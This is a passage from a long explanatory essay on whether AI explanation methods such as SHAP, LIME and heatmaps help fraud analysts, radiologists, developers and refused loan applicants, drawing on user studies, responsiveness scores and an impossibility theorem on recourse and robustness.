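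In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another carefully checked each one. The analysts suggested showing how reliable earlier explanations had been, and using the explanations to rearrange the screen so the important details were in one place. Feedback might also have helped, since the analysts normally hear which payments they got wrong but didn't during the experiment.

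### Eight versions of SHAP

The earlier studies may have used the wrong version of SHAP. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with the eight versions they had also compared by computation. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets covering credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. Each participant saw cases with different versions and cases with no explanation, in random order, which avoids the problem of showing the explanations last.

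The table gives odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds than with the score alone. For clarity, it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| How SHAP fills in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
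| Values from a past case (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from a counterfactual case | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a particular output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version significantly improved accuracy. The ratios fall on both sides of 1 and average slightly below it, so there is no sign of a general benefit. But the estimate for each version is imprecise, so a particular version could still improve accuracy by a useful amount. The best ratio, 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to being right 71% to 84% of the time with one.

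The effect on confidence is clearer. The conditional version has a ratio of 1.58, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.0. A participant with a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence without an explanation would have a 61% chance with this version. The counterfactual and average-value versions had similar effects. The other five had smaller effects, so the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is a little too strong.

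In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the usual computational tests didn't seem to predict which explanations people found useful. Versions that did well on deletion tests weren't rated clearer and didn't make people more confident. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, even though developers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. These tests may still help a developer check that an explanation matches the model, but they're a poor way to choose one for analysts.

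Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, employed six of the 2021 study's seven authors, four of nine in 2022 and five of seven in 2026. It offers explanations to its customers and would presumably prefer them to work, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the disappointing results. A bigger concern is that the studies aren't independent. They share several authors, and the first two used the same three analysts, retailer and model. Together they are good evidence about one kind of fraud review but much weaker evidence about analysts in general.

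### How can an explanation help someone who already has the data?

Software calculates an attribution from the model and the details of a payment, so it can't give any new facts about the payment to an analyst who already has those details. *Explanations are a means to an end* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) argues that researchers should use statistical decision theory to work out how much an explanation could improve a particular decision.

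Suppose someone has information $I$, chooses an action $a$ and gets a payoff $u(a, y)$ that depends on the truth $y$, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. The value of the information is the average payoff of a person who always makes the best possible use of it:

$$V(I) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,y) \mid I\big]\Big]$$

If $x$ is the payment's data, $s$ is the score and $e$ is the explanation, the explanation can add at most $V(s, e) - V(s)$ beyond the score. For an ideal analyst who can also use all the data, it adds $V(x, s, e) - V(x, s)$, which is zero because $e$ depends only on $x$ and the model.

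For example, suppose 200 payments of $100 have the same score and 30 of them are fraudulent. With the retailer's costs from above, accepting them all loses 30 × $300 = $9,000, and declining them all loses 170 × $80 = $13,600. An analyst who knows only the score should accept them all.

Now suppose the explanation attributes half of the scores to a new device and the other half to a large order, and that 25 of the frauds are in the new-device group. Declining that group loses 75 × $80 = $6,000, and accepting the other group loses 5 × $300 = $1,500. The total loss is $7,500, so the explanation is worth up to $1,500. But an analyst who had already noticed the new devices and knew how risky they were would gain nothing from it.

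The explanation is also worth nothing if it doesn't change a decision. If the two groups had 18 and 12 frauds, the analyst would have learned something true about the risk, but she should still accept both, because with these costs declining only pays if the chance of fraud is above 21%.

An explanation can help real analysts in ways it couldn't help a perfect reasoner. It can save them from searching through a long screen of details. It can also show them a pattern the model learned from hundreds of thousands of past payments, such as that new devices are riskier than they thought. Or it can show that the model relied on something the analysts know to be misleading, such as a foreign address for a customer who is on holiday.

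If an explanation doesn't improve decisions in an experiment, it may therefore have contained nothing that could improve them, or people may have failed to use what it contained. Researchers could distinguish these by testing whether a computer predicts fraud in past cases better from the score and the explanation together than from the score alone. None of the three fraud studies did this. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, in which case the analysts had little to learn from it.

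### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) got much better results with images. In two preregistered experiments, they randomly assigned people to see a score from 0 to 100, either alone or with a heatmap.

The first study took place in a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers who saw only the score averaged 88.6%, and those who also saw heatmaps averaged 96.3%, a difference of 7.7 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 12). The workers with heatmaps caught 93% of defects, compared with 82% for those without, and both groups took about 5 seconds per picture.

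In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed a lesion. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with heatmaps, a gain of 4.7 points with an interval of roughly 1 to 8. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the lesion-free X-rays with the score alone and 77% with heatmaps.

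These experiments found large effects among experts doing realistic tasks, and they made the right comparison. But only the X-ray experiment tested an attribution method of the kind described earlier, Grad-CAM. The factory's software compared a picture of each board with pictures of faultless boards and showed the differences in a heatmap, so it was closer to an image-comparison tool than to SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

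The experiments also had no placebo heatmap, so they can't show whether people benefited from understanding the model or just from being told where to look. The difference hardly matters to a factory manager who only wants to catch defects, but it does matter when generalising from these results to a list of features on a fraud analyst's screen.

### Does it help if people can check the explanation by eye?

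One possible reason for the difference is that a factory worker can look at the part of a circuit board highlighted by the heatmap and see whether a component is missing. A fraud analyst who reads that "time since last transaction" raised the score can confirm that the time is unusual, but she can't tell from this whether the payment is fraudulent.

| Task | What the person can check | Result compared with the score alone |
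|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | whether the highlighted component is faulty, with a picture of a good board for comparison | 7.7 points better; people followed correct scores more and overruled wrong ones more |
| Chest X-rays | whether the highlighted area looks like a lesion, which can be hard to judge | 4.7 points better; people followed correct scores more but may have overruled wrong ones less |
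| Card payments | whether the highlighted fact is true or unusual | no clear gain in accuracy or money; slower |

The idea fits the conclusion of an earlier review by Fok and Weld, which Müller cites, that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Another result from Senoner and colleagues supports it. They repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience of circuit boards, and the heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the workers. Comparing a marked spot with a reference picture doesn't take much expertise.

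Explanations shown as images don't always help, though. Müller reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance, and 47 of them included a comparison without explanations. Of these, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results. They also count small and large studies equally, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis, so they don't measure the size of the typical effect. But they do show that the gains in the factory and the X-ray experiment aren't typical.

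In many of these studies, people couldn't tell from the map whether the prediction was correct. If a network classifies a bird as a particular species and highlights its head, a person who can't tell the species apart still doesn't know which features of the head to check. Müller mentions the criticism that saliency maps generally don't let people verify the AI's predictions, though a map of a missing component seems to be an exception.

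The tasks also differed in other ways. The retailer's software automatically approved payments with low scores and rejected those with high ones, so the analysts saw mostly the cases where the model was least certain. An explanation of an uninformative score probably can't help much, whether or not anyone can check it. The circuit-board model had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on its own. The fraud analysts also did this work every day with the same data, while the heatmaps helped with a visual search in which small things are easy to overlook.

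The comparison therefore supports the idea but does not prove it. A better test would keep the task and model the same and vary only whether the highlighted region contains evidence a person can recognise. For now, it seems reasonable to expect an explanation that points to a visible defect to help more than one that lists six facts about a payment.

### Do explanations make people trust wrong answers?

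Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations which increase confidence but not accuracy risk automation bias, in which people defer to a computer too readily. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and people can feel more confident without doing that more often. The fraud analysts in 2022 reported more confidence but passed similar numbers of payments to senior colleagues.

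Senoner and colleagues measured something closer to over-reliance by separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score alone | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score alone | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

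The factory workers followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The radiologists followed it about 10 points more often when it was right, but also 7 points more often when it was wrong. The heatmaps seem to have made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI in general, rather than better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

The radiologists still did better overall, because the AI was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. Agreeing with it more often gained each radiologist about 4.4 correct answers on those 45 and lost about 0.3 on the other 5. With a less accurate AI, the same tendency would help less and could do harm. Both experiments also provide little evidence about wrong predictions, since the AI made only five mistakes in each, and the radiologists' 7-point difference may be due to chance.

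Müller found a similar pattern across the studies in which people had to classify the image themselves. Saliency maps usually helped only when the AI was right. One possible explanation is that the maps mainly encourage people to agree with the AI, but a map could also be more useful when the AI is right because it then highlights the relevant part of the image. Some studies in the review found that people uncritically agreed with incorrect predictions.

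An average gain in accuracy isn't enough to show that analysts are usefully checking the model. If most of the model's predictions in a test are correct, average accuracy could improve even if people get worse at catching its mistakes. A lender or hospital that employs people mainly to catch those mistakes should measure how many they catch with and without the explanation.

### Can attributions help developers find faults?

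Unlike fraud analysts or radiologists, developers can spend hours on one example if it might reveal a fault that affects thousands of cases.

The best-known positive result comes from the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using pictures in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

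| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve of the 27 students had already suspected the snowy background from the predictions alone. After LIME's explanations highlighted it, nearly all 27 worked out what was wrong. This is a striking change, but the experiment favoured the method because snow is easy to see and name. There was also no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the same pictures without the explanations.

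In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions could reveal a model's reliance on a spurious background, as LIME did with the snow. But when they asked people to judge whether a model was defective, people failed to identify the faulty models from the attributions and relied mainly on the model's predictions.

A developer who already suspects that a medical model is relying on a hospital's tag can look for the tag in the saliency map, but developers usually don't know in advance what the fault is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) examined this harder and more realistic case. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on artificial signals that they had added to the images, and found that the explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what signal to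 look for. The methods did especially badly with signals that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background.

Müller notes that saliency maps show which parts of an image a model uses, but not how it uses them. In the case of the blur, a map might correctly highlight the background of a blurred image, but a developer would probably think of the objects in the background before its sharpness. Adebayo and colleagues also found that attributions sometimes suggested a model used a spurious signal when it didn't. A developer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore still have to remove the tag and run the model again to check whether the tag mattered.

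Newer evidence from the wider literature is somewhat more encouraging. Müller found that saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, than in tasks about the image. In the tasks about the AI, the benefits were usually limited to cases where the AI was wrong, the cases developers care about most. However, predicting a model's output is only a substitute for the task of repairing it, and earlier research that both Müller and Amarasinghe and colleagues cite found that success on such substitute tasks doesn't reliably carry over to real decisions.

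There is also very little evidence from developers. Only four of the 68 studies (about 6%) tested AI experts, while at least 62% tested members of the public. An experienced developer might do much better than the average participant, because she would try several cases, notice that the same background kept appearing, and test her suspicion. But she might also be more likely to accept a map that confirmed what she already believed. Four studies are too few to show which effect is larger.

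## Does changing a highlighted feature change the decision?

Suppose the lender that refused the applicant with income 1 and savings 2 explains its decision by listing every feature with a negative attribution. With a reference of (3, 3), SHAP gave both features negative attributions, so the lender would list both income and savings. Only the income reason is useful to her, because her score is the smaller of the two features and only a higher income can raise it to the threshold of 2.

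In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) call this problem "reasons without recourse". They propose a way to measure it for one person and one feature, and use this measure to test the lists of features that SHAP and LIME produce for refused borrowers.

### The responsiveness score

For a refused person $x$, let $A_j(x)$ be the set of feasible changes to feature $j$. The responsiveness score of that feature is the share of those changes that lead to approval:

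$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(\text{the model approves } x + a \;\big|\; a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

Suppose the applicant could raise her income to 2, 3, 4 or 5. With savings of 2, her score would be 2 in all four cases, so the lender would approve her every time, giving income a responsiveness score of 1. If she instead raised her savings to 3, 4 or 5, her score would stay at 1, so savings has a responsiveness score of 0. A feature is responsive if its responsiveness score is above zero.

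If the threshold were 2.5, she would need to raise both features, so both would get 0. A person whose features all get 0 may therefore need to change several features together, or may have no way to get approved. Cheon and colleagues call the second case a fixed prediction.

A feasible change can include side effects. For example, if an applicant's account history grows by a year, the software also adds a year to her age. This partly answers Barocas and colleagues' objection that people can rarely change one feature alone, but only for links between features that someone has written into the software.

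Cheon and colleagues give the example of a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans gets a score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature gets 1. Age gets 0 because she can't change it.

They also say the score is an upper bound on a feature's true responsiveness if the software knows only the most obvious limits on what people can do. That isn't quite right, because the score is a share of the possible changes, and ruling out a change that doesn't work raises it. If the 24-year-old couldn't stop at one loan, both of her remaining options would work, and the score would rise from 2/3 to 1. A score of 0 is more dependable, because ruling out more changes can never make it positive.

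### How many refused applicants could one feature help?

Cheon and colleagues used three public credit datasets: a dataset of 5,842 home equity loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO, a German dataset of 1,000 applicants, and a dataset of 120,268 borrowers called Give Me Some Credit. On each, they trained a logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the features, and two models made of many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost.

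They turned most of the numerical features into yes-or-no statements, such as "monthly income is at least $5,000". This let the software try every feasible change to each feature and compute exact scores. The table shows what would have worked for the people each model refused.

| Data | Model | Nothing works | One feature is enough | Several must change together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
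| FICO | Random forest | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| FICO | XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| German | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
| German | Random forest | 28.6% | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| German | XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | 93.2% | 6.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |

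These figures describe the models and don't depend on the explanation method. The middle column of percentages shows the most often that any method could name a feature that would change the decision if changed alone. With logistic regression on the FICO data, even a perfect method could do this for only 41.0% of refused applicants.

The share of refused applicants who have no way to get approved can depend heavily on the model, and a lender that compared models only on accuracy wouldn't notice the difference. According to Cheon and colleagues, the three FICO models were almost equally good at ranking new applicants by risk. A random good borrower outranked a random bad one 78.8% of the time with logistic regression, 79.0% with the random forest and 78.5% with XGBoost. Yet XGBoost left 53.1% of the people it refused with no way to get approved, more than twice the share for logistic regression.

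A model can produce fixed predictions without anyone intending it. Cheon and colleagues describe 160 past borrowers using two yes-or-no features, whether the person is 60 or older and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. Among the younger borrowers, most of those with that much saved repaid and most of the others didn't. Most of the older borrowers didn't repay, whether or not they had that much saved. The most accurate model therefore approves only younger people with at least $60,000 in savings, and an older applicant can't get a loan however much she saves.

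SHAP would still list her lack of savings as a reason. The model approves 40 of the 160 borrowers, so its average output is 0.25. Knowing either that she is over 60 or that she lacks savings brings the expected output down to 0, and knowing the other as well makes no difference. Marginal SHAP therefore assigns −0.125 to each feature. This splits the difference between the average output and hers fairly, but it makes gaining savings look like a way to get approved, when the model would still reject her because of her age.

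### How often did the lists name something that works?

For each refused person, Cheon and colleagues listed the four features with the largest attributions. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no responsive feature.

SHAP named no responsive feature for 77.3% of refused applicants, but most of these failures were unavoidable. For 59.0% of refused applicants, no single feature would have worked, so any list would have failed. For another 18.3%, some feature would have worked but SHAP left it out. SHAP named a responsive feature for 22.7% of applicants out of a possible 41.0%, so it succeeded for about 55% of the people it could have helped. LIME succeeded for about 18% of them.

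The table gives the share of refused applicants whose list included at least one responsive feature. For the last two columns, the researchers first removed the features that people can't change.

| Data and model | Ceiling | SHAP | LIME | SHAP, changeable features only | LIME, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% | 29.7% | 23.2% |
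| FICO, XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| German, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% | 66.9% | 44.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% | 69.4% | 68.4% |

The results are worst on the German dataset. The logistic regression model denied 229 applicants, and SHAP didn't highlight a responsive feature for any of them, although nearly three quarters had at least one. The study treats 27 of the dataset's 36 features as unchangeable, including the purpose of the loan and the applicant's job, and these can easily fill all four places in an explanation.

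Even when a list succeeds by this measure, the applicant may first try changing a feature that can't help by itself. With logistic regression on the FICO data, every SHAP list included at least one such feature. This is partly because the lists always had four entries. When the researchers listed up to four responsive features per applicant, applicants with any had only 2.3 on average.

Lists based on the responsiveness score contained only responsive features in every case. This is because the method tests changes to each feature on the model and lists only those features that can change the decision, leaving the list empty if there are none. An attribution method can't guarantee this because it doesn't test whether a feasible change would cross the decision threshold.

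Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders withhold the explanation from people with fixed predictions and alert developers or regulators instead. US lenders can't withhold it, because they must give their principal reasons. The paper's claim that any explanation would mislead these people goes too far, since a list of reasons could still help someone notice that the lender has the wrong data. The paper also suggests that if only joint changes work, the letter could warn the applicant that changing one thing won't be enough, which seems sensible.

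### Is it enough to leave out what people can't change?

A simple fix is to compute the attributions as usual, then remove features such as age before choosing the top four. With logistic regression on the FICO data, the share of SHAP's lists that named anything that would work rose only from 22.7% to 29.7%. LIME improved more, from 7.3% to 23.2%.

The repair helped more on the other datasets. SHAP went from 0.0% to 34.9% with logistic regression on the German data, and from 53.2% to 66.9% on Give Me Some Credit, where the ceiling was 72.4%.

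The German improvement is less impressive than it looks, because only nine features remained after the repair. If exactly one of the nine is responsive for an applicant, four features picked at random will include it 44% of the time. If two are responsive, the random four will include at least one of them 72% of the time. Applicants with any responsive features had 1.8 on average, again counting at most four per applicant. Random lists would therefore have succeeded for at least 42% of the people logistic regression refused, compared with 34.9% for SHAP and 40.6% for LIME.

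The ranking rule may be part of the reason. In their appendix, Cheon and colleagues rank features by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign. If they built the main lists the same way, some places on them went to features that counted in the applicant's favour, such as a healthy bank balance, which she may have no room to improve. A real refusal letter would leave those features out, so the study may understate how well real letters do.

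More basically, a feature can be changeable in general and still be useless to a particular person. The filter would keep savings for the applicant with income 1 and savings 2, because people can save more. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) reports a similar problem with software that recommends specific changes. If a recommendation involves two or three features and one of them can't change, making the remaining changes rarely reverses the decision.

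A list can also leave out a feature that would change the decision. In the earlier scorecard example, a letter that compared the applicant with people who had only just passed wouldn't mention length of employment, although eight more months in the job would have got her the loan. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on models of house prices and wine quality, and found that on average 26% to 33% of the features ranked as irrelevant still influenced the predictions or the explanations.

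### Which way, and by how much?

Telling an applicant about a responsive feature may still be poor advice if the applicant doesn't know how to change it. Cheon and colleagues examined this with a second XGBoost model for the Give Me Some Credit data. This model used exact amounts instead of yes-or-no statements, and it refused 23,459 people. The software couldn't try every possible amount, so it tried 500 random changes to each feature. If 1% of the changes to a feature work, 500 random tries will miss them all less than 1% of the time.

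They then added two stricter conditions. Every change past some point must work, so that an applicant can't overshoot, and the feature must move in the direction most people would expect.

| At least one listed feature is… | Ceiling | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| responsive | 69% | 28% | 28% |
| responsive, with no risk of overshooting | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| responsive, with no risk of overshooting, and in the expected direction | 32% | 6% | 6% |

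One refused applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at any level below 50.4%, and also between 65.1% and 67.7%. It would approve her if she paid her debts down to 66%, but refuse her if she paid off more and got to 55%. She could not learn this from a letter that says only "credit utilisation".

Income was on 48.1% of the SHAP lists, and changing income alone could reverse the decision in 20.6% of those cases. Some of these people would have had to earn less. For example, an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 could get approved only by earning at least $581 less per month. Seeing "monthly income" in a refusal letter would not lead an applicant to expect this.

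These oddities come from the model, not the attribution method. The model ranked 93.7% of pairs of borrowers correctly on its training data but 83.0% on new data, which suggests that it had fitted some accidental patterns. A lender could avoid many such cases by using a model in which more income never lowers the score.

Some newer software treats the two questions separately. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational tool for credit scores that shows SHAP values in one chart and the effect of changing a single feature in another. According to the tool's instructions, the first chart explains the current score but doesn't predict the effect of a change, and the second can't be used to rank features by how much they mattered.

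### What the percentages depend on

Every figure in the study depends on assumptions about what people can change. Some of the constraints in the appendix are open to dispute, although Cheon and colleagues describe their constraints as conservative and indisputable. In the German data, they treat the loan's amount and duration as fixed, but a refused applicant could often ask for a smaller or shorter loan. In the FICO data, they treat an outside estimate of the applicant's risk as fixed too, although it would probably improve if she paid off debts. If people can change these features, some of the predictions that the study counts as fixed can change too.

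Other assumptions are too generous. The study counts an applicant as having recourse if a higher income band would get her approved, even if she has no prospect of a raise. For the model that uses exact amounts, the published limits allow monthly income of up to about $3 million and credit utilisation of up to 50,708 times the credit limit. If the software draws its 500 random changes evenly from ranges that wide, it will usually miss realistic improvements such as getting utilisation below 50%, so the study may count some features as unresponsive when they aren't.

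Turning amounts into yes-or-no statements also affects the results. With XGBoost on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 43.3% of SHAP lists had no responsive feature when amounts were converted this way, compared with 72% when they were left exact. The two versions also used different features and constraints, so the conversion may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large enough that none of the study's percentages should be taken as an estimate for real lenders, whose own models it didn't test.

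The study shows that many lists contain no single item that an applicant could use on its own. It had no human participants either, so it does not show how many people would treat a refusal letter as advice, which reason they would act on first, or what that would cost them. It also assumes that the model stays the same. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that if many applicants follow the same advice and the lender then refits its model, the advice may stop working.

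### Can advice be both useful and stable?

The responsiveness score doesn't require similar people to get similar advice, though that also seems desirable. If two applicants differ by a few dollars and the lender advises one to raise a feature and the other to lower it, both have reason to distrust the lender. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method can always give useful advice and also keep it similar for similar people.

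They read an attribution as a direction. A positive number tells the person to raise the feature, and a negative number tells her to lower it. They then define two requirements:

- **Recourse sensitivity**: if the person can get what she wants by moving no further than some distance $\delta$, the attribution points in a direction that gets her there. If several directions work, any of them will do, and if none works, the attribution can be anything.
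- **Robustness**: the attribution is a continuous function of the person's features, so it never jumps.

The conflict can arise even with one feature. Suppose the score is $x^2$, the lender approves scores of 1 or more, and a person can change $x$ by at most 1. The lender then refuses everyone whose $x$ is between −1 and 1. Let $a(x)$ be the feature's attribution for a person with value $x$.

1. A person at 0.1 can move up to 1.1, which scores 1.21 and gets her approved. If she moves down, she can only reach −0.9, which scores 0.81. The same is true for everyone between 0 and 1, so useful advice must have $a(x) > 0$ there.
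2. For everyone between −1 and 0, only moving down works, so $a(x) < 0$ there.
3. If $a$ never jumps, $a(0)$ must be the limit of the positive values on its right and also of the negative values on its left. The only number that can be both is 0.
4. But a person at 0 can get approved by moving to 1 or to −1, and an attribution of 0 points to neither.

So a method can help the person at 0 only if it is unstable, meaning that its attributions change abruptly when the input changes slightly. The table shows how some methods handle this model.

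| Method | Person at −0.1 | Person at 0 | Person at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Distance to the nearest approved value | −0.9 | −1 or 1 | 0.9 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad point in the right direction for everyone except the person at 0. Their values are also tiny for everyone close to her, so people who take a small attribution to mean that the feature hardly matters would ignore good advice. Integrated Gradients also points upward for the person at −0.1, but moving up can't work. The last method's advice is always useful, but its direction flips at 0.

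The conflict remains when both directions work for a range of people rather than only for someone exactly at 0. If people can move by 1.2, that range is −0.2 to 0.2. Stable advice still has to go from negative at −0.3 to positive at 0.3, so it must equal zero somewhere in between, where it recommends neither direction even though both would work. The conflict disappears if people can move by 2, because moving up then works for everyone the lender refuses.

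Fokkema and colleagues also built an example with profile pictures. The model accepts a picture if the person stands out from the background, and its score is the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. The user could have gotten one rejected picture accepted by darkening the background. For that picture, the gradient methods and LIME with its usual patches gave every pixel zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same very small negative value, and LIME with two hand-drawn patches gave every pixel a large positive one. None of these attributions helps the user, because making the whole picture lighter or darker leaves the contrast unchanged. For another rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with its usual patches pointed to a change that would work.

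### Which models have this problem?

The full theorem covers any number of features and many goals, such as raising a score by a fixed amount or doubling it. It applies to every attribution method, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies only to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. But it proves only that, for any given distance $\delta$, some model causes the conflict. It doesn't show that a particular lender's model does.

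The model that refused the applicant with income 1 and savings 2 approves everyone whose income and savings are both at least 2. This approved set is convex, which means that a straight line between two approved applicants never passes through a refused one. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the approved set is convex and people can change any of their features, the shortest route to approval is always unique and changes smoothly from person to person. For this applicant, that route is to raise income by 1. For someone with income 1.1 and savings 1.9, it is to raise income by 0.9 and savings by 0.1.

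A small change to the rule brings the problem back. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose income or savings is at least 2, people can raise one feature by at most 1, and each letter names one feature. An applicant with income 1.5 and savings 0.5 can get the loan only by raising income, and one with income 0.5 and savings 1.5 only by raising savings. Every applicant between them whose income and savings add up to 2 has at least one feature that works. But advice that names one feature at a time can't change smoothly from "income" to "savings" without reaching zero for both somewhere in between. The applicant at that point gets no advice, although she could have got the loan by raising one feature.

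An ordinary trained model can have the same problem, as in the case of the credit study applicant who was using 99% of her credit. With her other details fixed, the model approves her at a utilisation below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but refuses her between those two ranges. If people can change their utilisation by at most 10 percentage points, someone at 55% can succeed only by lowering it and someone at 61% only by raising it. Stable advice must therefore fail for someone between 55% and 61%.

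### Ways around the conflict

Fokkema and colleagues think that usefulness should come first when the two requirements conflict, and this seems right for a refused applicant. A lender could then accept that its advice sometimes changes abruptly between similar applicants. When any feature can change, only a vanishingly small share of possible inputs have two equally short routes to approval. But each tie also affects the people near it. In the $x^2$ example, people at −0.01 and 0.01 are almost identical but get opposite advice.

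A lender could also use only models with convex approved sets, such as a simple weighted sum with a threshold. Fokkema and colleagues consider this too restrictive to be workable, since adding a single squared feature can bring the conflict back. Credit scoring may be an exception, because many lenders already use scorecards that add up points, but even there the points for a feature can rise and then fall as its value increases.

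Another option is to describe the change more abstractly. For the profile pictures, "increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture, but the user then has to decide whether to make the background lighter or darker. That is easy with a photo, but an applicant told to "improve her credit profile" learns very little.

The most promising option is to offer several changes instead of one. In the $x^2$ example, the lender could send everyone a letter with both distances. The person at 0.01 would read "up by 0.99 or down by 1.01", and the person at −0.01 would read "up by 1.01 or down by 0.99". The two letters are almost the same, and each includes a change that works. The lender also doesn't have to guess how far each person can move, although people won't be able to make some of the listed changes.

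If the lender instead lists only the options it thinks are within reach, the list can still change suddenly between similar applicants. When people can move by at most 1, the person at 0.01 sees only "up" and the person at −0.01 sees only "down". If people can move further, the lists overlap, and people close to each other always share at least one option. But a model with 20 features can have far more combinations of changes that would work than fit in a letter. If the lender shortens the list to the best few, two similar applicants may again get quite different advice.

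## Does advice on what to change serve affected people better?

A lender can search for a change that would reverse the decision and tell the applicant about it, rather than rely on a list of attributions to include something useful. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people that they got their score because certain variables had particular values, and that they would have got a different score if those variables had specific different values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change to the person's data is as small as possible.

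### How the search works

For a model $F$ and a case $x$, the software looks for a changed case $x'$ with the desired score $y'$ by solving

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(F(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score, and the second is the distance from the person's real data. In practice, the software solves for $x'$ repeatedly with larger and larger values of $\lambda$ until the score is close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

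$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance between people's values of feature $k$ and the median value. A change therefore counts as small if the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the advice short.

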